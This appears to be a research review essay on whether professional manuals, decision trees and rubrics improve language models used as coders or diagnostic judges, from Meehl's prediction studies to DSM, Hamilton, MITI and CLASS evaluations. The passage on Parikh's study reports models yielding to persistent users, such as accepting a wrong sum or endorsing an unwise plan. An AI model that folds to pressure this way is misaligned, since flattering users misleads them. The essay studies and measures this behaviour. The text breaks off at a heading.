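In a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how each of 3,000 offenders would do by counting how many of 21 facts about them, such as age and number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much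 worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 studies that compared clinical judgment with mechanical procedures. By "clinical" he meant any conclusion that an expert reaches informally, whether about a patient or about a student's grades. A mechanical procedure, such as a regression equation or a tally, always gives the same answer for the same data. The mechanical procedures did at least as well as the experts in every study, if one corrects a statistical error in the single study that Meehl had counted in the experts' favor.

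Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies. The mechanical procedure was clearly more accurate in 64, the experts in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A difference counted as clear if it was at least about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. The full report of that meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. That advantage is modest, but the experts usually had more information than the formula and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference.

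In 1941, Wittman published a scale, much like a coding manual, for predicting which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Raters scored each patient on 30 variables. Some were fairly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman then combined the scores using weights chosen in advance from earlier research. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff. People still made the individual judgments, some of them very doubtful, and the fixed rule only combined them.

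### Objections, and the difference between a formula and a manual

Many clinicians reply that they use both methods, so they don't need to choose between them. Grove and Meehl accept this for research, where ideas can come from anywhere, but not for decisions about individuals, where somebody has to combine the facts either by judgment or by formula. A more serious objection is that a formula ignores any fact it wasn't built to include. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema every week and has just broken his leg. An expert who knows about the leg will predict that evening better than the formula. The meta-analysis suggests that experts see such exceptions more often than they occur, since extra information rarely made experts more accurate than the formula.

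Another objection is that, in diagnosis, "more accurate" can mean either catching more true cases or raising fewer false alarms. According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), differences between rules and doctors probably come from different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor with a lower threshold will catch more true cases but also raise more false alarms, so which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

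The main difficulty in applying Meehl's evidence to model judges is that a manual isn't a formula. His evidence mostly concerns how to combine facts already collected, whereas the MITI mostly specifies which facts coders should record and what to call them. Many of the formulas also used weights derived from known outcomes, and Grove and Meehl found that such weighted equations did best. The MITI's thresholds for good practice are based on expert opinion instead.

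Research on job interviews offers a closer comparison. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a set scale. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed decades of hiring research and ranked structured interviews first among selection methods. Structured interview ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews. The paper also concluded that earlier estimates for most methods were too high by 0.10 to 0.20. Critics dispute its statistical choices, mainly because of how they affected the estimate for tests of mental ability.

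However, structuring an interview changes both the questions and the scoring. A model judge that reads a finished transcript can't ask the client anything, so only the structured scoring applies to it. The gap between 0.42 and 0.19 doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the scoring.

### Psychiatric diagnosis with decision trees

*Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on models. It uses teaching cases from a companion book to the DSM-5-TR, the current edition of the American diagnostic manual. Each case describes a patient, and the diagnoses its authors intended serve as the right answers.

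Under direct prompting, a model read the case and produced a list of diagnoses. Under the alternative method, it answered yes-or-no questions based on the decision trees in the DSM-5-TR *Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, which clinicians use to rule conditions in or out. Its answers determined the path through the tree, so the model never chose a diagnosis outright.

Sarma and colleagues had to adapt the trees first. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they set aside some of their 93 cases for refining the prompts. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had trouble distinguishing "substance use" from the side effects of medicines, and they misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers reworded the questions until the models interpreted them correctly, so they tested a version of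 the handbook tuned to these models.

The two main measures were sensitivity, the share of the true diagnoses that the model found, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the model's diagnoses that were right. With the trees, GPT-4o's PPV rose from 40.4% to 65.3%. Its sensitivity fell from 76.7% to 70.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant. The preprint gives slightly different figures.

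Suppose a set of cases contains 100 true diagnoses. Prompted directly, GPT-4o would find about 77 and add about 113 wrong ones. With the trees, it would find about 71 and add about 38, so the trees would remove roughly 13 wrong diagnoses for each right one lost. Few people would object to that in a tool for the public, but a screening service that follows up every suggestion with an interview might prefer the longer list from direct prompting.

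The gain extended beyond GPT-4o. Sarma and colleagues scored the three models on both the exact diagnosis and its broader category, which gave six comparisons. PPV rose significantly in all six, and the F1 score, which balances PPV against sensitivity, rose significantly in five. Sensitivity fell significantly in four, meaning that the models missed more of the correct diagnoses when they used the trees.

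This result doesn't establish that manuals improve diagnosis in general. The cases, the intended diagnoses and the trees all come from the DSM-5-TR and its companion books, so a model that follows the trees gets credit for agreeing with the DSM, even where its categories are disputed. Teaching cases are also tidy, and Sarma told Dolan that real-world diagnosis is much harder and that he would expect much worse performance there. The result also looks very much like a higher threshold for diagnosis, since GPT-4o mostly just diagnosed less freely. If that is all the trees did, there may be simpler ways to get the same effect.

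### Cutting wrong diagnoses without the handbook

Sarma (2026) tried two of them in a follow-up from the same group, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*. The study used 106 cases from the same book and four newer models. OpenAI's o3-pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran without this step.

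Each model first listed its diagnoses directly. In a separate self-verification condition, the model then compared those diagnoses in pairs and judged whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other better. If it kept only one, the other came off the list. The prompt named the two diagnoses but included no criteria, definitions or branching questions from any manual.

The table converts the results of both studies to the number of diagnoses per 100 true diagnoses. The GPT-4o figures come from its sensitivity and PPV, and the rest come from the counts in the follow-up.

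| Model | Direct prompt: right / wrong | Added procedure | With the procedure: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77 / 113 | Decision trees | 71 / 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 / 82 | Self-verification | 74 / 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 / 66 | Self-verification | 74 / 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 / 53 | Self-verification | 74 / 41 |
| o3-pro | 83 / 29 | Self-verification | 77 / 25 |

Both reasoning and self-verification raised PPV significantly, and neither had a significant effect on sensitivity. So a developer can remove many wrong diagnoses by having the model check its answers, without giving it anything from the handbook. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-verification removed 54 wrong diagnoses across the whole set and only 3 correct ones.

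In the last row, o3-pro, prompted directly, found more of the true diagnoses than GPT-4o did with the trees, and it made fewer wrong ones. Self-verification did little to help o3-pro, removing 8 wrong diagnoses but also 9 right ones. Sarma found no significant interaction between reasoning and self-verification, so this result could be chance, but the pattern across the four models fits the idea that extra procedure mainly corrects careless mistakes by weaker models.

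The follow-up did not test o3-pro with the trees, so it does not show whether they would help that model. The two studies also used different sets of cases. The follow-up does show that a gain measured on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, may not carry over to its successors. To show that a manual helps a current model, researchers have to test that model both with the manual and with direct prompting.

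One case in the set had no correct diagnosis, but every model diagnosed the patient anyway. Self-verification can't fix this because it stops when only one diagnosis is left.

### Testing definitions and steps separately

A decision tree gives a model the manual's content and also makes it work through that content in a fixed order. Other researchers have come closer to testing the effects of content and order separately.

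*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka et al., 2026) tested ten models using the AMDP system, a manual of 100 items for recording psychiatric symptoms. The models read transcripts of three interviews with a trained actor, who played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. They rated every item as absent, present or not assessable, and Lenz and colleagues compared the ratings with those of an expert panel. The models worked without the manual's definitions in one condition and received them ten at a time in the other.

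Adding the definitions barely changed mean accuracy, which was 0.63 without them and 0.61 with them. Four models improved and six got worse, some by a lot. Qwen3-Next fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.40 to 0.54. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both went from 0.70 to 0.72, or about six more correct ratings out of 300 each.

The result is evidence against the assumption that adding a manual to the prompt can only help. But three interviews are too few to settle the question, and fuller definitions have helped models in other tasks, such as coding political events. Even without the definitions, the models had the AMDP's item names and answer options, and they may have learned much of the rest of the manual in training.

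Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, looked at the order of steps as well. They had ChatGPT sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into the 21 major topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, a scheme that political scientists in many countries use to track what governments deal with. They tried four kinds of prompt:

- the topic names alone
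- examples of cases with their correct topics
- definitions of the topics, with key indicators for each
- step-by-step instructions to link evidence in the summary to a topic's criteria and give reasons before choosing

The step-by-step prompt agreed best with the human codes, with an accuracy of 0.775 and a kappa of 0.744. Its Krippendorff's alpha was 0.746, which is high enough only for tentative conclusions by the standard Hila and Hauser adopt. They kept refining this method until it reached substantial agreement, so part of its lead may come from the extra work.

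ChatGPT did much worse when Hila and Hauser gave it the project's numerical codes instead of topic names. They think the model draws on what it already associates with words like "health" or "defense". If so, even the prompt with names alone conveyed much of the scheme, and none of the four prompts elicited free-form judgment.

### Conduct Under Pressure

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) directly compares two written schemes in a study of how AI models behave when a user pushes them. Parikh gave 60 models from 13 companies nine scenes in which a user makes the same demand over four turns. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take, or approval for a plan to quit work and day-trade.

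Every transcript gets one code for the outcome, "held" or "folded", depending on whether the model kept to a position that Parikh had written down beforehand. It can also get any of 17 codes for manner, such as naming the user's feelings, warning of consequences or citing the model's own nature or rules. To build the codebook, Parikh read 40 transcripts, noted 97 codes and grouped them into categories. Six model coders, two each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then applied the draft to all the transcripts. Parikh revised the draft once, based on their disagreements, and then froze it.

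Before writing the codebook, Parikh had drawn up a simpler set of marker rules for the outcome. To compare the two, he coded the outcome himself in 198 transcripts from which no codebook examples were taken, and measured how well the six model coders agreed with him. Kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.81 with the marker rules and from 0.84 to 0.91 with the codebook.

Parikh concludes that the codebook, not the coders' general competence, produced the improvement. That seems right, since the same models coded the same transcripts both times. But the result doesn't show that structure beats free judgment, because the marker rules were structured too. The study compared a tested scheme with an untested one. Parikh also wrote both schemes and provided the reference codes, so kappa here measures how well each scheme conveyed one person's reading to a model.

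That reading is debatable in places, as Parikh says himself. In one scene, a student who is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an Etsy shop asks the model to just be happy for them. Many models warned the student twice and then apologised for the warnings. The codebook counts this as folding, and by that definition the models folded in 83% of the runs. Parikh had three model coders re-examine these cases, and the coders found that in 87% of them the model only took the warning back, without endorsing the plan. A reader who thinks the apology was kind can recount the results, which would be impossible if a model judge had returned "gave in" without a rule.

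Some findings hold under either count. Newer models folded less often. When Parikh counted only endorsements as folding in the scenes about bad plans, the correlation between folding and a public index of capability was about −0.67 in both sets of scenes. How models held firm differed more by company. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned and offered alternatives more often than average, while OpenAI's named feelings and warned less often.

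### Human coders and adjudication in Parikh's study

Parikh and two student assistants independently coded 50 transcripts using the manner codes. Their alpha was 0.46, while the six models had an alpha of 0.66 on the same transcripts. The models were more consistent, as Parikh says, but the students had trained for about 45 minutes, whereas training for motivational interviewing usually takes 40 hours. Better-trained people might have closed some of the gap.

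Parikh then applied one set of written rules to the disagreements between the human and model codes, accepting 113 additional marks and removing 73. Afterwards, the human alpha was 0.79, and the kappa between his own codes and the models' majority was 0.83.

This is partly circular, as Parikh acknowledges, because he made all the rulings himself and at least three of the models had already proposed 112 of the 113 marks he accepted. His agreement with a second person is more reassuring. That person started after Parikh had adjudicated his own codes and never saw the models' marks, yet the adjudication raised their agreement from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warning. The models seem to have pointed out things Parikh had missed that the second person also saw.

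The adjudication also changed the results of the alt-test, a test of whether a model can stand in for one of the human coders. Four of the six models passed against the original human codes, but none passed against the adjudicated ones. The models' codes hadn't changed, but the human coders agreed with one another far more after adjudication, so each coder was harder to replace.

In an early run, Parikh's codebook still included notes on how reliable each code was. The model coders used a code less when its notes mentioned low agreement, so he removed the notes. Reliability figures are useful to a human reader of a manual, but a model may treat them as instructions. This may matter to anyone who pastes a whole manual into a prompt.

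### Information, order and provenance

A manual could help a model judge in at least three ways. It supplies information, such as definitions and rules for borderline cases. It may impose an order in which to consider things. It also comes from a profession that has used it for years. The comparisons above confound these three to varying degrees.

| Study | What all versions had in common | What the more structured version added |
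|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues, decision trees | Case description | Handbook content, fixed order, a set path to the diagnosis |
| Sarma, self-verification | Case description, DSM-5-TR diagnosis names | A second look at pairs of diagnoses |
| Lenz and colleagues | AMDP items and answer options | Definitions |
| Hila and Hauser | Names of 21 policy topics | Examples, definitions or reasoning steps |
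| Parikh | Codes for held and folded | Definitions developed from transcripts and revised once |

Lenz and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of added information alone, and they found little benefit. The self-verification study suggests that procedure can help without added information. The decision trees gave the largest gain, but they introduced the handbook's criteria and a set order of questions at the same time. To separate the two effects, a study could give a model the criteria as plain text and let it answer in any order, or have it answer an equally long series of questions that it wrote itself.

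None of these studies isolates the effect of a manual's origin. Doing so would require comparing a professional manual with a rubric that a model wrote for the same task, matched for length, number of codes and answer format. A fair comparison would also need human reference codes from people who had learned neither scheme, because coders trained on the MITI will naturally agree with a model that uses it. Client outcomes would be a better standard than human codes.

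Models have probably been trained on the best-known manuals, so in such an experiment, a model that writes its own rubric for motivational interviewing may largely reproduce the MITI from memory. A manual that had never been online would allow a cleaner comparison, but most manuals that professions rely on have been online.

Hila and Hauser describe an earlier study that hints at how the comparison might turn out. Bijker and colleagues had ChatGPT code forum posts about changing sugar consumption ten times. The average kappa was 0.84 when ChatGPT derived categories from the posts, and 0.66 when it had to use the Theoretical Domains Framework, an established scheme. An established scheme can evidently be harder to apply consistently than categories derived from the data, although these two schemes differed in more than their origin.

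Parikh also asked whether models could have written his codebook. Two model runs read the same 40 transcripts without seeing his codes. The run given no description of the study produced 15 of his 17 manner categories. The run given a one-sentence description produced all 17, but it proposed 34 categories in total, including several that later proved unreliable. When Parikh asked three other models to rank the 17 codes by how well two readers would agree on them, their ranking correlated only 0.28 with the agreement he had observed, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few codes. The human coders' own patterns of agreement were not very similar either, so the observed agreement was a noisy target.

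If that result holds more widely, a model can draft a plausible list of categories in minutes but can't predict which ones people will apply the same way. An established manual may come with that knowledge, from years of coders disagreeing over it. Its advantage would then come more from the published reliability figures for each code than from the wording of its definitions, which a model can imitate. Those figures come from human coders, so whether the same codes are easy or hard for models has to be measured separately.

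## How well models apply established manuals, code by code

A model can apply one code in a manual about as well as a trained person but barely be able to apply another. A single reliability figure for "the MITI" or "the Hamilton scale" averages these results and may not describe any individual code. Much of the difference is between low-inference codes, such as questions, and high-inference codes, such as empathy. Some codes don't fit that pattern, though, and some high reliability figures result from how researchers calculated them.

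### A rare code with a concrete rule

In the Rorschach test, a person looks at ten inkblots and says what each might be. An assessor codes every response and adds up the codes across the whole record, called a protocol. The Morbid Content code has a clear rule: it applies when the person describes something damaged ("a butterfly with a broken wing") or attributes distress to an object ("a sad dog").

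In *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment* (*Assessment*, 2026), Pimentel and Meyer built a model coder for Morbid Content and tested it in two stages. In the first stage, pre-validation, they chose a model and repaired the prompt. They used 60 responses that assessors had already coded, half with Morbid Content and half without, so that a model that always answered "absent" would not look accurate. Three of the nine models did not meet their requirements for format and reliability. Among the other six, GPT-4.1 agreed best with the assessors (kappa 0.72) and GPT-4.1 Nano worst (0.42). They continued with GPT-4.1 Mini, which agreed with the assessors nearly as well as GPT-4.1 and cost 80% less.

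They then went through the model's errors and rewrote the rules. An early prompt led the model to code any fire or explosion as morbid, so they changed the rule to require that the person describe a damaged object. They also told the model to count blood only when it implies an injury, and to count tombstones but not COVID-19 masks. They stopped changing the prompt once the remaining disagreements were mostly about doubtful cases.

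The second stage, validation, used 2,176 new responses from 84 patients at a Chicago hospital, in which Morbid Content occurred at its natural rate. The model coded all of them three times. Pimentel and Meyer made no further changes to the prompt, so they avoided the risk of overfitting that Borse and colleagues acknowledged. Kappa with the original assessors' codes was 0.72 to 0.74. The assessors had coded Morbid Content about 200 times. The model found about 160 of these cases and also coded 60 to 70 responses that the assessors had not.

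The model coded individual responses for morbid content less reliably than students do. In earlier research on Rorschach scoring, experienced coders reached a kappa of 0.90 and students 0.81. But when Pimentel and Meyer added up the codes for each patient, the ICC between the model's totals and the assessors' was 0.94 to 0.95, about the level that experts reach with one another. Misses and false alarms partly cancel within a protocol, and the ICC is also higher because the patients differed greatly in how many morbid responses they gave. The model is therefore good enough to show how much morbid content a patient produced, but less reliable about any single response.

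Pimentel and Meyer suggest that an assessor could review just the two to four responses that the model flags in a typical protocol. This would save a lot of reading and catch the false alarms, but it would not catch the one case in five that the model missed. The model provider's content filter also blocked several dozen responses as inappropriate at first, which is a risk with any code about injury or violence. Both researchers disclose ties to the company that sells the scoring manual.

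### From open questions to complex reflections

In motivational interviewing, low-inference and high-inference codes occur in the same conversation. Cardozo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and two certified facilitators code the same 72 facilitator messages. The messages came from two Spanish-language practice sessions of a Colombian programme on adolescent substance use, in which a chatbot played the adolescent.

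| Code | Times used (person 1, person 2, model) | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between the model and each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 14, 14, 14 | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Open question | 21, 22, 20 | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Affirmation | 13, 11, 14 | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Closed question | 12, 13, 16 | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Simple reflection | 4, 3, 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
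| Complex reflection | 4, 3, 0 | 0.55 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

On the first three codes, the model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. It found no complex reflections, in which the facilitator puts into words a meaning or feeling that the adolescent only implied. Percent agreement on that code was still 94% to 96% because the code rarely applied, as in the sycophancy example, where the lazy coder scored 95%.

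The bottom two rows depend on very few messages. The counts imply that the two people agreed on only two complex reflections, so the kappa of 0 comes from a handful of missed cases and doesn't show that the model can never recognise one. The 0.79 for simple reflections also depends on two messages. Still, Cardozo and colleagues note that earlier systems, trained on coded sessions, were also weaker on reflections than on questions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Closed questions don't fit the pattern, because the model did worse on them than the people did, even though they were common and easy to identify from their wording. The margins of error overlap, however.

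Failing to recognise complex reflections would matter more than the code's rarity suggests. A model that never assigned the code would place every counsellor below the MITI's threshold for complex reflections, even if it counted questions accurately.

The same three coders also completed a checklist of 21 facilitator steps for each session, such as explaining confidentiality. The two people had a kappa of 0.53 with each other, while the model had a kappa of 0.67 with one of them and only 0.26 with the other. In the second session, the model ticked 20 of the 21 steps, while the people ticked 16 and 17. The disagreements clustered in two stages, the assessment of risk and the discussion of how important and achievable change seemed to the adolescent. Cardozo and colleagues think these items require a coder to interpret what the facilitator intended.

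In *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model choose a broad category for each utterance and then a specific code. Accuracy fell from 82% on the broad categories to 68% on the specific codes for counsellors, and from 88% to 76% for clients. These percentages include chance matches, so they aren't comparable with the kappas above. People find this coding hard too. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025) gives a human baseline for a similar task, coding 821 utterances from a chatbot's conversations with smokers. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several coders, was 0.68 for the counsellor's utterances and 0.67 for the clients'.

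### Symptoms in a depression interview

The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale is a standard measure in antidepressant trials. A clinician interviews the patient and scores 17 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 52. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model prompt for each symptom. The model searched the interview transcript for evidence, wrote a justification and then gave a score. Vail and colleagues left out two items, slowed movement and agitation, because a transcript can't show them.

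One study tested five models on 204 interviews from two research projects. The human raters had trained until their agreement (intraclass correlation) was at least 0.8. The models' total scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 with the human totals, but the correlations for single symptoms varied far more. With Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation was 0.87 for suicide, 0.76 for guilt and 0.75 for depressed mood, but only 0.37 for the physical symptoms of anxiety and 0.20 for psychic anxiety (worry and tension).

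Vail and colleagues attribute this to the limits of text, since patients can describe suicidal thoughts, whereas clinicians judge anxiety partly by watching the patient. But on the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, which the study also covered, the same model had correlations of 0.76 for anxious mood and 0.78 for tension using the same interviews. DeepSeek R1 had a correlation of 0.87 for digestive symptoms on the anxiety scale and 0.03 on the depression scale. The transcripts evidently contained enough information, so the cause probably lies in the depression scale's rules, the human ratings or the handling of the data. All the weak items come after the two items that Vail and colleagues left out. Misalignment between the two sets of item scores would produce that pattern without affecting the totals, so it is worth ruling out.

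In one of the two projects, where a single person had rated each interview, Vail and colleagues also had a senior rater with 13 years of experience re-rate the interviews on which the model and the original rater disagreed most. The senior rater did not know the earlier scores. Added up over these interviews, the model's totals were 22 points away from the senior rater's, and the original raters' totals were 26 points away. The paper does not give the number of interviews, and a four-point difference is close to a tie. Still, the result suggests that the clinician is not necessarily right when a model and a clinician disagree sharply. All five researchers work for Deliberate Solutions, the company that developed the system.

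Even a model that ranks patients well may put them at the wrong level. Vail and colleagues tried adding expert conventions for doubtful cases, such as not counting insomnia that has an obvious external cause. This raised DeepSeek R1's correlation with the human totals from 0.800 to 0.877, but its ICC for absolute agreement stayed at 0.774, and its average error grew slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 points. (The abstract gives 0.877 as the figure for absolute agreement, but in the results it is the correlation.)

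### Who was right about the Kenyan sessions?

Scoring a whole session is harder than coding single remarks. Shamiri is a programme in Kenyan secondary schools in which trained young adults lead four weekly group sessions on themes such as gratitude. Supervisors can listen to only a few of the sessions. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) describes shamiriAI, a system that transcribes the recordings and has Gemini 2.5 Pro score each session from 1 to 7 on six dimensions. Two supervisors from other areas scored the same 52 sessions without seeing the model's scores.

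| Dimension | Model's average | Supervisors' average | Sessions within one point | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required Contents (compulsory elements) | 3.23 | 6.14 | 6% | 0.00 |
| Clarity | 4.50 | 5.89 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Thoroughness | 4.81 | 5.78 | 40% | −0.06 |
| Specifics (the right topic and activities) | 5.54 | 5.82 | 79% | 0.03 |
| Purity (nothing from outside the programme) | 6.31 | 6.08 | 73% | 0.20 |
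| Skill | 6.46 | 5.87 | 71% | 0.12 |

The gap of almost three points on Required Contents is surprising because coding this dimension seems to require little inference. It covers whether the leader included compulsory elements, such as explaining confidentiality and its exceptions.

Lilan and colleagues mostly side with the supervisors. They think the model looked for scripted wording, while the supervisors accepted a paraphrase or a local idiom. The transcripts were also poor. The students and leaders mixed English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a Kenyan urban slang, and the transcription software had a word error rate of 34% in a separate test. The software could easily have missed a short remark that completed a required step. But transcription errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the model gave high scores for Specifics using the same transcripts.

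There is also a case for the model's strict reading, since the programme's own definition calls these elements non-negotiable. The supervisors' average score for Required Contents was at least 5 in every session, and they agreed only moderately with each other across the six dimensions. They may have been generous to colleagues in their own programme, or the sessions may simply have been good. The scores can't show which, so someone would have to check the recordings against a list of the compulsory elements. Lilan and colleagues plan to put such a list into the model's next prompt, and the supervisors could use one too.

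The better results in the table are also hard to interpret. Lilan and colleagues report substantial agreement on Specifics, Purity and Skill, with values of 0.69 to 0.76 on Gwet's AC2, the version of AC1 for rating scales. The supervisors agreed with each other less (0.42 to 0.60), but the model was compared with their average, which Mukherjee and colleagues found is easier to match than one person's scores. The ICCs are also close to zero. On Specifics, both the model and the supervisors gave most sessions a 5 or 6, so their scores were usually close even though the model hardly distinguished the sessions the supervisors rated higher from those they rated lower. Lilan and colleagues reasonably attribute the low ICCs to the narrow range of the human scores, but that range also means we can't tell from these sessions whether the model can distinguish good delivery from bad.

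### Ten dimensions of a classroom

The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) is a manual for observing how teachers interact with children. Observers score ten dimensions, including Positive Climate, Productivity and Quality of Feedback, on a scale from 1 to 7. In *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), eight trained raters scored videos from Hong Kong kindergartens. GPT-5 received the manual and 16 practice transcripts with the human scores, then scored transcripts of 71 further observations, each 15 to 20 minutes long.

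The weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.68 between the model and the raters, at the low end of the raters' own range of 0.67 to 0.86. But on individual dimensions, the correlation between the model's scores and the raters' ranged from 0.44 for Positive Climate to 0.03 for Productivity, and six of the ten correlations were not statistically significant.

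The kappa appears to pool all ten dimensions, which would explain the difference. Some dimensions get high scores in nearly every classroom and others get low ones. The raters' average was almost 7 for the absence of a negative climate and about 2.4 for Concept Development, which concerns how teachers extend children's thinking. A coder who gave every classroom these average scores without reading a transcript would not be distinguishing between classrooms at all. Yet judging by the averages and spreads that Fong and colleagues publish, this coder would get a pooled kappa of about 0.8 with quadratic weights, a common choice, which is higher than the model's.

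Fong and colleagues had expected the model to do best on Instructional Support, the group of dimensions that depends most on what the teacher says. Its correlation there was only 0.20, compared with 0.41 for Emotional Support. Having the evidence in the transcript isn't enough, because a coder who can read all the teacher's questions still has to judge whether they developed the children's thinking.

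Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models score transcripts of American primary school mathematics lessons on seven dimensions taken from CLASS and a scheme for mathematics teaching. The models agreed more with one another than with the expert raters, who had watched the videos. Each model's scores on different dimensions also rose and fell together more than the experts' did. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models rely on a shared general idea of good teaching. If so, a model's seven scores may reflect little more than one overall impression, which a manual's separate codes are supposed to prevent.

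### Codes and outside measures

Three of these studies also tested validity, by comparing the model's codes or scores with something measured separately.

Pimentel and Meyer compared each patient's count of morbid responses with five scales of depression, anxiety and related distress from the MMPI-2, a self-report questionnaire. The correlations were 0.54 to 0.65 for the assessors' counts and 0.59 to 0.71 for the model's, so the model's counts were at least as strongly related to the scales. But they chose these patients because they had responded to both tests in a similar style, and earlier work had found strong correlations in this group. Without such matching, correlations between Rorschach scores and self-reports are typically about 0.08. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's codes can stand in for the assessors' codes, but much weaker evidence that Morbid Content measures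 distress in patients generally.

Ali and colleagues tested a prediction from the theory of motivational interviewing, that clients who talk themselves towards change are more likely to change. They used the model's codes to measure how the balance of clients' arguments for and against changing shifted during each of 106 conversations. The slope of that shift correlated at 0.28 with an outcome that a separate survey measured a week later. The model's codes therefore carry some information, but the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in outcomes, and with 106 conversations the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.09 and 0.45. Human codes for the same conversations would help show whether the link is weak because of the model's errors or because the trend itself predicts little.

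Hardy and Kim got a much worse result when they compared the models' scores with value-added measures, which estimate how much more a teacher's pupils learned in a year than expected for similar pupils. Models that agreed better with the expert raters did not agree better with pupils' learning, and for many the relationship with learning was more negative. Combining the models made this relationship worse, whether they counted only unanimous scores or gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so switching models would probably not fix the problem.

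Value-added measures are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, while each model saw only part of a lesson, so even an excellent coder's scores might have correlated only weakly with them. That could explain results near zero, but it doesn't easily explain why closer agreement with experts so often went with a worse match to learning. For a scheme like this one, agreement with experts is not enough to show that a model's scores identify the teaching that helps pupils.

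### What predicts success

The codes that models apply well tend to have cues that a coder can point to in the transcript, such as a stated fact, a broken wing or an answer to a direct question about suicide. The cue also has to be in the model's input. Vail and colleagues were sensible to leave out movement, and a developer working from transcripts could also leave out any code that depends on tone of voice.

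Models also tend to do better on common codes, but it is hard to separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. In Cardozo and colleagues' sessions, complex reflections were both rare and high-inference. Morbid Content was also rare, at about 9% of responses, but the model found four in five cases using a concrete rule and a prompt that the researchers had corrected against known mistakes. Rarity may therefore affect how well performance can be measured more than it affects performance itself.

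The human baseline determines what a poor result means. Trained coders agree closely on giving information, so a low kappa for a model on that code would point to a fault in the model or its prompt. But two certified facilitators had a kappa of only 0.25 on simple reflections, and supervisors gave nearly everyone high scores on Required Contents. A developer adjusting a prompt for either code might not be able to tell whether the model was improving. People need to agree on how to apply such codes before anyone can measure how well a model applies them.

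## Whether a model follows the definitions it is given

A model can give the right code without using the manual's definition. "Protest" is an ordinary word, and a model trained on millions of news stories can recognise most protests from the category's name alone. Its codes will agree with those of trained coders wherever the manual's definition matches everyday usage, so a high kappa doesn't show that the model applied the manual. Rule adherence is the degree to which a model's codes follow from the supplied definitions rather than from label names, the order of the entries or associations from training.

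The distinction matters most where a profession gives a common word a narrow meaning, as the MITI does with "Affirm". *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares several definitions of protest that researchers use. ACLED, a hand-coded dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes hunger strikes, labour strikes and events where the protesters are violent. CAMEO, a scheme for automated coding of news, counts hunger strikes and labour strikes as protests and has no minimum number of participants. A lone prisoner's hunger strike is therefore a protest under CAMEO but not under ACLED. A model that coded by the everyday meaning would give both projects the same count, which would be wrong for at least one of them.

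Human coders who find a gap in a definition usually ask about it during the pilot rounds ("Do labor strikes count?"). A model may return a plausible label without asking, a risk that Halterman and Keith call "silent failure".

### Three tests on a hunger strike

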